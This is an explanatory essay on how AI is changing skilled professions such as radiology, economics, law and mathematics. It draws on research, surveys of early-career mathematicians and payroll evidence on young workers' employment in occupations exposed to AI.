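This limit looks temporary, because more training might well fix a habit of stopping too early, much as Kimi learned from practice to finish its programming tasks properly. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) reports that some new radiology practices already call themselves "AI-native" and claim to be more efficient. Rules about payment and responsibility could last longer, since governments have to change them and patients may object. Demand is the hardest part to predict. If AI halved the work on each scan and the number of scans stopped growing, hospitals would need fewer radiologists even under today's rules.

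AI also makes it harder to train doctors, a problem similar to the one that has made Suvrat Raju stop taking doctoral students in physics. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, points out that a doctor can't safely hand a task to a machine without understanding the task well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. Trainees used to gain this understanding by reading thousands of scans themselves.

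### Economics

Economists can rarely run an experiment on a whole economy, so they look for events that resemble one. Suppose one state raises its minimum wage and a similar neighboring state does not. If employment then falls by 1% in the first state and rises by 2% in the second, an economist might estimate that the higher wage reduced employment by three percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, relies on the assumption, which no computer can check, that employment would otherwise have changed in the same way in both states.

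AI does well once someone has chosen the question. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Serafin Grundl gave AI agents and human economists the same questions about cause and effect. The two groups' median estimates were similar, but the humans produced more extreme estimates. Every AI model that reviewed the work ranked three AI agents above the humans, though AI reviewers may simply prefer work that resembles their own. Grundl concludes that AI will let economists do empirical research on a larger scale.

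AI does much worse when it also has to choose the question. APE, a project at the University of Zurich, uses AI models to produce papers on economic policy, from the idea to the final draft. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compared 912 of these papers with 41 by people. In the project's own tournament, the human papers won 82.9% of their match-ups. The judge was again an AI model, so a preference for AI writing can't explain everything.

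Li then scored the ideas and the execution separately. Models trained to predict where a paper would be published gave the human ideas a 47.1% chance of being exceptional, on average, and the AI ideas 16.5%. Execution scored 4.38 out of 5 for people and 3.84 for AI. Relative to how much the papers' scores varied, the gap in ideas was about two and a half times the gap in execution. The AI papers also used a narrower range of methods, with 74% relying on difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the human papers.

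The comparison is hard on AI in that the human papers had already passed review at two leading journals, while nobody had selected the AI papers. Seven of the AI papers beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. That is under 1%, but AI can write papers by the hundred, and seven papers of that standard would make a good career. But somebody has to separate them from the other 905, and unlike the results that OpenAI published in October, they don't come with Lean certificates. Economics could get the same flood of papers as high-energy physics and have more trouble telling which ones to believe.

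Economic theory is closer to mathematics, and AI is correspondingly better at it. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), an economist at Emory University asked several models to check four published papers, each with an error he had helped find or correct. The correction to one of them, a well-known 1985 paper by Jean Tirole, had come out only in May 2026, and AI produced a different counterexample from the published one. But he warns readers who skim the transcripts not to conclude that the best model would have found the errors on its own.

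How well AI can check other people's empirical work is less settled. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared how well each kind of team assessed whether published social science could be reproduced. Hundreds of researchers took part, and a study that large takes so long to publish that the models in it were probably well behind today's.

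Research assistants are likely candidates for replacement by AI in economics, because they clean data, write code and search the literature. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) looked at 56,585 records of working papers. Between 2022 and 2026, the share of papers from research institutions that thanked an assistant stayed between 27% and 32%, while the share that declared the use of AI rose from zero to about one in six. Among papers by the same economist, those that declared AI use thanked more assistants and were longer. Perhaps AI makes economists more ambitious, or perhaps they use every kind of help on their biggest projects. Acknowledgements don't record how many hours an assistant worked, so some of the work could have disappeared without changing these figures.

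Economics is currently limited mainly by a lack of good ideas. This may change, because developers can train models on economists' judgements about which questions are worth asking. The shortage of natural experiments will remain, however, since even a brilliant AI economist would have only one Great Depression to study.

### Law and the humanities

Lawyers and historians can disagree even when they have the same evidence. Judges on the same court write dissenting opinions, and historians still argue about who was to blame for the First World War.

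One way round this is to ask practitioners which piece of work they prefer. In September 2025, the newsletter Import AI (2025) described GDPval, a test in which experienced professionals compared AI's work with that of people in their own occupation, without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Newer tests from Mercor and SemiAnalysis include legal work, and the best models do far better on Mercor's than on SemiAnalysis's. These tests suit work whose requirements lawyers can agree on in advance, such as whether a contract covers late payment, but are less useful for judgements such as whether a client should sign it.

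Disagreement among experts also makes it hard to measure how good an AI is. Suppose, as an invented example, that any two senior lawyers comparing a pair of contracts agree on the better one 70% of the time. On the simplest assumptions, each lawyer then sides with the majority of the profession about 82% of the time, because 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70. An AI that always picked the majority's favourite would therefore agree with a given lawyer only about 82% of the time. An AI with better judgement than the majority would get a lower score, and a developer who trained it on those scores would make it worse.

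Lawyers have a partial check that historians lack. Clients often want to know what a court will decide, so a firm could ask a model to predict future rulings and count how many it gets right. That would take months or years and cover only disputes that reach a court, but it would build a track record. Until then, clients have little reason to trust an AI's advice on a serious matter, and they may want somebody they can hold responsible if it is wrong. AI will probably overcome their lack of trust sooner than their wish for somebody accountable.

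Historians have no such check, but that need not keep AI out of their field. A model could write a persuasive book on the origins of the First World War, and historians would argue about it as they argue about one another's books. Unpublished documents are a greater obstacle, but they become less of one as archives scan more of their collections.

If AI became as good as the best historians, historians might not agree that it had happened. They may never be able to date the change the way mathematicians can date AI's first major result to May 2026. It may therefore be impossible, even afterwards, to measure how much later AI succeeded in history than in mathematics.

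### Whether a more general AI would remove these limits

Many of the limits above exist because AI can do only part of a job. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies doctors' labour markets, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that doctors' jobs won't go away until AI can do all of their tasks, because doctors spend the time they save on the remaining ones. He expects most jobs to be reasonably safe in the medium term, but only if AI doesn't reach artificial general intelligence. Dwarkesh Patel expects automated AI research to produce something close to that by 2030.

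A general enough AI would overcome several of the obstacles. It could read the whole scan, look up the patient's history and telephone the surgeon, instead of answering one question about one type of image. If a client left out an important fact, it could ask. A shortage of data would also matter less if the AI learned as efficiently as a person, because radiologists learn from far fewer images than the millions that today's tools can require.

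Protein design offers some support for this view. A general model has nearly matched the specialised model that biologists used to need for one task, and OpenAI's unreleased model has outperformed that specialised model on a computer test. But OpenAI still relied on specialised models to choose which proteins to test, and general models still do badly on difficult scans.

Responsibility and trust would be slower to change. An AI that made fewer mistakes would be cheaper to insure, but each mistake would still affect thousands of hospitals, which is what worries insurers now. Some patients will want a person however good the machine is. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a computer can't hold a crying patient's hand.

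More intelligent AI would help least where the delay comes from the human body. It could design better drugs, run more trials at once and find patients for them faster, but each patient in a year-long trial would still have to take the drug for a year. Even if Patel is right and AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030, a typical drug whose development began in 2026 would still be years from reaching patients.

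## Doing a mathematician's tasks and taking a mathematician's job

Radiologists have kept their jobs for ten years partly because AI could do only some of their work. Mathematicians are a harder test of the displacement premise, because the models that solved the famous problems can do the part of the job that universities have rewarded most.

AI automates a task when it does the task well enough that nobody needs a person for it. A job is lost when an employer dismisses someone or does not replace someone who leaves. A mathematician can also lose a role, which means that the post and salary continue but the work that justified them is gone.

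Mathematicians who feel threatened by AI don't all fear the same thing. *The AI Invasion Has Come for Mathematics* (Abbes and Miller, 2026) compares AI to an occupying power that is "threatening our livelihood", which is a fear about jobs. Scott Aaronson described a different loss, one a professor could suffer while still being paid. After the Navier–Stokes result, he wrote that he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?*, 2026).

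### What universities pay mathematicians for

A university mathematician does at least six kinds of work, and AI is much better at some of them than at others. The entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Task | How far AI had got by November 2026 | What it earns a mathematician |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Solves many open problems, some of them famous | Jobs, promotion and grants |
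| Posing questions and building theories | Little evidence that it can | Prestige, but usually late in a career |
| Explaining results | Often good at answering questions about a paper, but its own papers can be hard to follow | Little |
| Refereeing | Lean can confirm a formal proof, but people still judge whether the result matters | Almost nothing |
| Teaching | Can tutor a student at any hour | Much of the salary |
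| Advising students | Suggests ideas and finds sources, but can't vouch for anyone | Little, though the profession's future depends on it |

Teaching is the main reason to expect mathematicians' jobs to last. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) point out in *Mathematics of the Future* that universities still teach students in person, even though excellent lectures have been online for years. They add that universities change slowly, and that donors have endowed a noticeable share of mathematics posts with money that generally can't be used for anything else.

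But teaching protects fewer jobs than it seems to. A department that offers 60 courses a year needs 20 professors if each teaches three and spends the rest of the time on research. If the university decides it no longer needs their research, it could have each professor teach six courses and employ only 10, cutting half the jobs without students noticing a difference.

Whether AI takes mathematicians' jobs depends a lot on what universities think they get from research. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, says that mathematicians are funded as if their product were theorems, and that they use teaching to justify the funding. He considers theorems only a by-product. In his view, the real product is human understanding, which nobody has worked out how to pay for.

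### Why the job might survive

Collas takes this idea from William Thurston, who compared measuring progress by theorems to printing out the first 10,000 prime numbers. Understanding AI retells how Thurston learned this early in his career, when he worked on foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. He quickly proved a string of dramatic theorems but did much less to communicate the ideas behind them. Other mathematicians left the subject, and it died. Thurston had thought that people wanted answers, but he concluded that they wanted personal understanding more.

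If Thurston is right, AI can produce any number of theorems without doing the mathematician's real job. But as a young man he emptied a subfield by proving too much too fast, and AI could do the same to many subfields at once. Timothy Gowers worries about a future in which the literature is vastly larger but almost all of it resembles old papers that nobody reads any more, because no community of experts understands it.

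In a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, Terence Tao said that mathematicians do research for several reasons, such as solving problems, understanding the world and building a community. For a long time nobody needed to rank these goals, because solving a hard problem usually advanced the others too. AI makes it possible to solve a hard problem without advancing the other goals. Tao called the result "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" (Howlett, 2026, *The summer AI ate math*).

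Tao also said that mathematicians were very close to seeing someone prove and verify a major result that no human could explain. Four months later Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) ("Young mathematicians lose heart: a survey from MIT's mathematics department") reports that mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere began writing a readable guide to the proof within days. Writing the guide is real work that exists only because AI did the proving, and Tao expects much more work like it. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he predicts that a shortage of proofs could turn into a glut, leaving mathematicians to decide which results matter and how to present them.

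Jordan Ellenberg was more cheerful in his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong*. Computers had taken over many calculations that used to count as research, and mathematicians had stopped calling those calculations mathematics and moved on to something harder. Ellenberg wrote that if machines took over much of today's research, mathematicians would reclassify that as computation too. Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who won a Fields Medal this year, expects AI to handle the technical details while people supply new theories. Deng also expects mathematicians to keep redefining what counts as a detail.

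Mathematicians have so far kept ahead of automation by moving on to work that machines can't do, but automation used to advance more slowly. A doctorate takes about five years. If the skills a student learns in the first year count as mere computation by the third, many mathematicians may fall behind AI even if the profession as a whole keeps ahead of it.

Daniel Litt thinks mathematicians would still have work even if AI surpassed them. In his blog post *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, he imagines a library that holds a proof of every theorem, with guides who can find any answer and explain it. He thinks mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited" and would start asking questions at once, and that their work would not be done until they understood the answers.

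Litt is probably right about how mathematicians would behave. His library example shows that people would still want to do mathematics, but not that a university would employ them to do it, since libraries don't usually pay their readers. The library also has excellent guides, and so far AI companies have been better at producing mathematics than at guiding people through it.

Other optimists rely on what AI still can't do. In August, Schneier and Rafi's essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier on Security, 2026) sorted AI's results into counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove and applications of known techniques where nobody had thought to use them. Schneier and Rafi thought that an expert in algebraic number theory who had set out to refute the unit distance conjecture would probably have succeeded, but that such an expert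 had no reason to try. They had not seen AI develop a substantial new theory to solve a problem. Toby Ord also sees very little evidence of such abilities so far.

The lack of evidence that AI can build new theories means less if few people have looked for it. AI companies have mostly given their models problems that someone had already stated, partly because a program can check the answers. Schneier and Rafi are confident that AI will eventually build new theories, and they guess it will happen "sooner rather than later".

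### Why it might not

Jacob Tsimerman told Understanding AI that he has heard this kind of reassurance before. People first said that AI could speak but would never do mathematics, then that it could do contest problems but would never do research, and now that it will never build theories. Tsimerman is "quite confident" that AI will very soon surpass professional mathematicians at what they currently do, and he doesn't think the profession will continue in its present form.

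Two failed predictions are weak evidence that a third will fail. Contest answers and proofs can be checked, but nobody has a quick way to check whether a new concept is worth having, so AI could still fall short at theory-building. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thinks the evidence fits either outcome. But given Tsimerman's argument, it is unwise to plan a 40-year career around one remaining weakness of AI.

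In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) worries about something that could happen even if AI never improves again. Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, thinks his best theorem is one he never wrote down. He announced it as a remark on the last slide of his last invited talk and hoped that some bright young mathematician would work out the details. Nobody had a reason to, because he had already claimed the result and there was little credit left for doing the rest.

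An AI company that announces hundreds of results in a day may do the same to hundreds of problems. The damage isn't certain, since mathematicians simplified the non-sofic group proof soon after OpenAI published it. But that result was exceptionally interesting, and mathematicians are less likely to volunteer to simplify the proof of a minor lemma.

Bessis also writes that, by custom, mathematicians get no credit for definitions, explaining things counts against them, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He thinks his own most important contribution was a pair of definitions in a paper he never submitted to a journal. But his standing rose permanently only when he used one of them to settle a well-known conjecture. If mathematicians' real product is understanding, as Thurston held, then the profession has been rewarding something else, proofs of hard theorems, which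 AI has now made easier to produce.

Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, considers the argument that if the purpose of mathematics is to find truths, society should divide its mathematics budget according to how many truths each recipient can produce, whether that recipient is a person, a computer or "a plank of wood". Aougab rejects this argument on the grounds that mathematics is by definition a human practice. Mathematicians may find that convincing, but funders could still accept the argument and divide the budget this way.

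Some officials already reason this way. Michael Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame pointed Understanding AI to a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue about the future of mathematics departments, reaches much the same conclusion as Bessis. One speaker is sure that human understanding of mathematics will stay valuable, but is "quite pessimistic" about whether the institutions and incentives that pay for it will last.

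### Predictions that autumn overtook

Several reassuring statements from earlier in 2026 are now out of date. *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians*, a February post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), compared AI to a graduate student early in training. It also quoted the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, who considered mathematics "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model having a genuinely new idea. Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* credited AI with solving competition problems and verifying existing proofs. According to DeepTech, Tao estimated in October that people and AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis together in about 2050. Alpöge and Claude proved it the next month, after about six weeks of work.

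Schneier and Rafi wrote in August that AI was nowhere near as capable as experienced mathematicians. They may have been right about a mathematician's whole job, but the Navier–Stokes proof made their claim outdated within weeks when it came to solving stated problems. The October results also weakened the idea that AI supplies details for a human plan, since most of those results came from a single prompt.

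Understanding AI interviewed over 20 mathematicians at the congress in July and came away thinking that the field's structure would stay the same if AI stopped improving. In October, Etingof and Gerovitch wrote that even if AI progress stopped that day, nobody could keep practising mathematics in the old way.

The claims about theory-building have not been refuted, but they are slightly weaker, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis may turn out to contain a new theory. Ellenberg and Litt did not predict what AI would fail to do, so no theorem can refute them. Whether their arguments protect anyone's salary depends on employers and on whether people want the job.

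### A survey of early-career mathematicians

Most of the people quoted so far have secure posts. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to hear from people who don't. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, they began with a questionnaire for their own department, then wrote a longer one for everyone else, which was open from 17 September to 8 October. They asked colleagues at other universities to share it, often through departmental mailing lists, and it also spread by word of mouth and in conference group chats.

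The survey received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. About 85% came from graduate students and 15% from postdocs, researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate. Most respondents work in pure mathematics. Nearly all answered before OpenAI released its October results, and all answered before anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Brandenberger and colleagues present most of the answers as charts. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, by the essayist Alberto Romero (2026), and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* give the percentages. A tenure-track job normally leads to a permanent professorship.

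| Subject of the question | Answers | Gloomier reply | More hopeful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a couple of months earlier | 266 | 69.9% lower | 9% higher |
| Effect of AI on getting a tenure-track job | 262 | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier |
| Effect of AI on motivation to do research | 263 | 77% less motivated | 10% more motivated |
| Using AI for research | 230 | 54.8% dislike it | 31% like it |

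The first figure is the share of respondents who became less likely to stay, and it doesn't measure how much less likely they became. If every respondent had gone from 90% sure to 85% sure, the figure would have been 100%, even though most of them would still have stayed. Radar Digital reports that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI but only 8% had decided to.

The sample is also self-selected. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so there is no response rate, and a student who is upset about AI is more likely to fill in a form about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the invitation reached 3,600 people and that only 30% of those who didn't respond had become less likely to stay. The true share would then be about 33% instead of 70%. The bias could also run the other way, because anyone who had already quit was unlikely to get the email. Brandenberger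 and colleagues don't claim the survey is rigorous and call it "an informal temperature check". They opened it nine days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, when feelings about AI were presumably strong.

Even a third would be a lot of people to lose confidence in two months. Respondents' comments also describe things that have already happened. One had been working on a problem with a group that had agreed not to use AI. A visiting student heard about the problem, then sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof. Another had collaborators whose papers became worthless when AI companies announced overlapping results. Several no longer discuss unfinished work, and one has stopped listing open questions at the end of papers. Thurston wanted mathematicians to build a shared understanding, which they can't do if they are afraid to talk.

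One respondent commented that they felt demoted from collaborator to "machine checker" after several professors each sent them an AI-generated proof to check. Another asked what value a tenure-track professor would bring in five or ten years. One of the respondents whom AI has made much more productive is more pessimistic as a result, because AI seems likely to take over the remaining work within a year or so.

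Brandenberger and colleagues also asked survey respondents whether they would still want the career if "proof digestion" became its main creative task, as many senior mathematicians recommend. They defined proof digestion as everything between validating a proof and the community deeply understanding it, such as giving talks and writing survey articles. According to DeepTech, more than half said no.

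This seems inconsistent with another of DeepTech's findings, that respondents' favourite part of mathematics was understanding a field deeply, ahead of solving problems. Digestion, after all, consists of understanding. One respondent's comment suggests a possible explanation, which is that understanding comes from failed attempts and reading a finished proof is no substitute. The respondent compares an AI proof to a solid bridge between two peaks. Someone who crosses it has never touched the rock in the valley and doesn't know why the bridge had to go there.

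Others doubted that anyone would fund digestion on a large scale, and noted that the people who recommend it tend to have tenure. If AI becomes good at explaining its own proofs, that work may not last either. There may therefore be few paid jobs for readers in Litt's library, and many of the mathematicians who trained to write the books don't want those jobs.

### Posts, applications and departures

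So far there is little sign of job loss in mathematics, mainly because it is too early for any to show. There seems to be no public count yet of this autumn's mathematics posts. Even a count might not reveal much, because universities often approve a post months before they advertise it, and the first major AI result came only in May.

When the figures arrive, they will be hard to interpret, because academic hiring was weak for other reasons. In linguistics, Deal (2026), in *Job market update, fall 2026*, counted the professor-track posts advertised between 1 July and 15 November and found that this year had the third-worst start on record, after 2020 and last year. Postings have been declining for ten years, mainly in North America and Britain, and that decline can't be attributed to AI that proves theorems.

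Economists could use difference-in-differences to separate the two causes, by comparing mathematics with subjects that faced the same budgets but no surge in proofs. The method can't separate them completely, because AI can cause a budget cut. One respondent imagined an administrator choosing between hiring a postdoc at $40,000 a year and giving a professor $2,000 worth of tokens. An administrator who believes that comparison will cut the post, even though the comparison is unfair to the postdoc, who may also teach and can become a professor. The price of a successful proof also leaves out the failed attempts and the cost of developing the model, as Collas points out about OpenAI's August results.

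Budget cuts alone can also make young researchers less confident of staying in academia. In March 2025, soon after the US government began changing how it funds science, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedical research for *Before the Exodus?*. Barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than said they had thought so six months earlier. According to AAU, an association of American research universities, respondents gave both answers at the same time, so the earlier figure depends on memory.

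Biomedical researchers lost that much confidence without any AI system solving the famous problems of their field. The MIT survey's headline question was only whether the chance of staying had changed, with no mention of AI, so some of the 69.9% may have been thinking about money. Still, the funding changes were more than a year old by then, and the question covered only the previous couple of months, when the big news in mathematics was AI. Funding cuts may explain why many young mathematicians were already nervous, but AI better explains why they became more nervous over the summer. The two worries also overlap, since DeepTech reports that nearly 70% fear that research money is moving to private AI companies.

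Nobody seems to have counted how many mathematicians have left for AI companies. Tsimerman went to OpenAI, and Ken Ono left academia for Axiom. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an academic mathematician writes that senior researchers are leaving for the leading AI companies and that many more will follow. These mathematicians left for employers that wanted their skills, not because AI had taken their jobs, which suggests that mathematical skill still has value. But their departments may be worse off, particularly if they can't afford replacements.

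In September, Ono told about 150 people at the University of California, Berkeley, that students might be "graduating into a profession that might not even exist". Quanta Magazine reported that the audience was angry. Ono's new employer benefits if people believe this, but many of his listeners probably half believed it already.

Applications for doctoral places may provide the first hard evidence. Many American departments have deadlines around December, so this year's applicants are the first to choose since the summer's results. Washington University in St. Louis also expected a fall in graduate enrolment to come first, but thought it might be five to seven years away. If undergraduates come to share the mood in the MIT survey, enrolment could fall next autumn.

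### Losing the beginners' problems

A profession can stop training new members long before it dismisses anyone. Mathematicians learn research by doing it, usually starting with a problem that an adviser thinks is new, manageable and a little dull. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu describes a cycle in which students try to solve a problem, build some intuition for it, and move on to another. After many repetitions, they may be ready to mentor someone else. Trying to solve the problem used to be the longest step, and AI has made it much faster.

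One respondent to the MIT survey got a first paper this way. An older graduate student needed someone to do some simple but tedious calculations that extended an earlier result. AI could now do these calculations easily, but at the time they gave the respondent a project, a lot of practice and a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. The older student asked for help because the work needed doing, and with AI it would probably have been quicker to do it without the respondent.

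This respondent wants advisers to keep giving such problems to students. As in physics, though, the student no longer gets an original result, and publications also show people who don't know the student that he or she is capable. Another respondent asked how a hiring committee could recognise talent if AI can replicate the candidate's papers, and noted that older professors proved themselves before the question arose. Other evidence of ability has the same weakness. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) says that programmes train and assess students partly through problem sets and dissertations, and that students can use AI to avoid work they don't want to do. Mathematicians have proposed new ways to judge candidates, but most departments were still using the old ones to hire this autumn.

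Avoiding AI also has disadvantages. One doctoral student refuses to use it because they want to learn to solve problems, and sees students who use it publish more. Another sometimes asks AI to explain an argument instead of working through it, and finds the next argument harder to work through alone. More than half of those who evaluated AI for research disliked using it, yet 62% of those with a subscription paid for at least part of it themselves, probably because they were afraid of falling behind.

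AI also helps students learn. Some respondents can read papers much faster because they no longer have to wait a week to ask their adviser a question. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, told Understanding AI that he used to face 500 pages of a textbook without knowing whether any of it applied to his problem. He now goes straight to the parts he needs and feels more motivated to read them. A student who learns this way might reach the research frontier sooner, but would still need unsolved problems to work on.

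*Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that talented people who would once have gone to graduate school may decide that there is no meaningful future in it. Some may decide this before anyone knows whether AI can take over a mathematician's job. Even if they are wrong, their choice could leave the subject without a next generation of mathematicians.

The damage would appear slowly. Suppose a group of departments has 300 professors, 10 of whom retire each year. Training a new professor takes roughly eight years, including the doctorate and a few years as a postdoc. If no students started after 2026, people already in training could fill every vacancy until about 2034. Until then, nobody would lose a job and the number of professors would stay at 300, but it would then fall by 10 a year. If the departments noticed in 2035 and began to recruit students again, the first of them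 would be ready in about 2043, when roughly 210 professors would be left.

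## Jobs in other skilled occupations, and whether mathematicians were first

A collapse in recruitment in mathematics is so far only a forecast, but employers in several other occupations seem to have been hiring fewer young people since 2022 or 2023, long before AI settled a famous conjecture. This is a problem for the order premise, that mathematicians are affected first.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

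In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) compared these young workers to canaries a year before Sutherland made the same comparison for mathematicians. They used payroll records from ADP, which, according to Fortune (2026), serves roughly one in six American workers. They ranked occupations by exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, and followed employment in each age group after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

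Exposed workers may happen to work for companies that are shrinking for other reasons, so the economists also compared workers inside the same company in the same month. Suppose a company has 100 young programmers and 100 young warehouse workers. If it loses a big customer and ends up with 90 of each, the comparison shows no effect of exposure. If it ends up with 78 programmers and 90 warehouse workers, the number of programmers has fallen 13% relative to the number of warehouse workers (78/90 ≈ 0.87).

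The main estimate in the August 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* was also 13%. This was the relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, after adjusting for changes affecting each company. More experienced workers in the same occupations had no such decline. With data to October 2025, the estimate rose to about 16%.

A revision in August 2026 put the gap at 19%, but this figure is not comparable with the earlier ones. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).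 The gap on this measure was 15% a year earlier, so it has widened, but roughly half of it comes from employment growth in the less exposed occupations.

The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs, and base pay has hardly changed. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where they use it more as an aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge learned through practice. Newly qualified accountants and new doctoral students in mathematics both have mostly codified knowledge.

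### Interest rates, over-hiring and timing

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the Stanford economists mistook an ordinary slowdown for an effect of AI. Both critics are economists at Google, which sells AI and would presumably prefer that explanation, but they make a serious case.

Their main objection is about timing. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out, just as the US Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest-rate rises in 40 years. For software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the decline among young workers had happened by June 2023, before most large employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot. OpenAI had released the interface that companies needed to build ChatGPT into their own software only in March 2023,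 and it did not launch a version with privacy assurances for companies until August.

They also point out that a hiring freeze automatically shrinks the youngest age group. If an occupation had equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and employers hired nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 would lose a quarter of its members, because the 25-year-olds would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would replace them. Older groups would also lose their oldest members, but workers from the group below would replace them. Someone who looked only at the totals for each age group would conclude that employers had singled out young workers.

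A temporary hiring freeze explains a sudden drop better than a gap that keeps growing. If the freeze lasted through 2022 and hiring then returned to normal, the missing workers would have been 22 that year. They would have turned 26 in 2026 and left the youngest group, which would by then be back to its normal size. Instead, the gap was wider in June 2026 than in July 2025. Employers must have kept hiring too few young people for exposed occupations, and something other than the original freeze has to explain why.

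Interest rates are a possible reason. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider those industries especially sensitive to interest rates. The Stanford economists disagreed in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), finding that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, depends heavily on rates but has very little exposure to AI.

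The critics and the reply both rely on a 2020 study of how interest rates affect different jobs. The critics cite its finding that rate rises hit workers harder if their tasks are easily automated. But in 2020 "easily automated" meant routine work, which is not what language models do best, so the reply uses the study more convincingly. The reply's argument isn't conclusive, though, because the study doesn't separate young workers from old ones and groups occupations into broad categories.

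When the Stanford economists compared workers within companies, the decline became noticeable only in 2024. They concede that something other than AI probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. This concession on timing makes their case more believable, because by 2024 companies could buy the tools they had lacked in early 2023.

The other common explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. However, the gap remains when the economists exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

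The Stanford economists list other reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks when they account for education, so part of it may reflect a bad few years for graduates in general. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and since the economists improved their data, the estimates from within companies have become more sensitive to how they are calculated. They say their results are descriptive and do not prove cause. AI is a plausible cause of much of the widening since 2024, but it is a poor explanation for what happened in 2022.

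### Danish workplaces that adopted AI

If AI is behind the decline, companies that use it should have cut back on young workers more than companies that don't. This can't be tested with the Stanford payroll records, because they show each worker's occupation but not whether the employer uses AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) tested this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. With the national statistics office, they surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, accountants and legal professionals. The latest round, from late 2024, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours, then used difference-in-differences to compare workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who hadn't.

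They found no effect on average earnings or hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations was falling in Denmark too, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged employees to use chatbots than at those that didn't, even when the employer also paid for training and a company chatbot.

Chatbots did change the work. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with such initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced, and 85% of users spent the time they saved on other parts of the job. Some used chatbots to move into better-paid occupations, but too few to change average earnings.

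This is the best evidence against the Stanford interpretation, but it has two gaps. The Danish records stop in December 2024, only a year after the American decline begins to show up within companies, and before AI agents could do long pieces of work alone. The comparison can also miss people who lose work because their customers use AI. If a manufacturer starts translating its own manuals with a chatbot, its translation agency has less work whether or not the agency uses AI itself.

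American evidence is mixed as well. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also found a decline in junior employment, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update*. They used job advertisements that mention AI skills to identify companies that had adopted AI, though Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this captures who uses a chatbot. But a team from Yale's Budget Lab reported in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the mix of occupations in the American workforce had stayed broadly stable for 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

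The Yale result is compatible with the Stanford one. People aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so even a 19% shortfall among them would barely change the mix of occupations. The Stanford economists also found no widespread displacement across the economy.

### What the national figures can and can't attribute to AI

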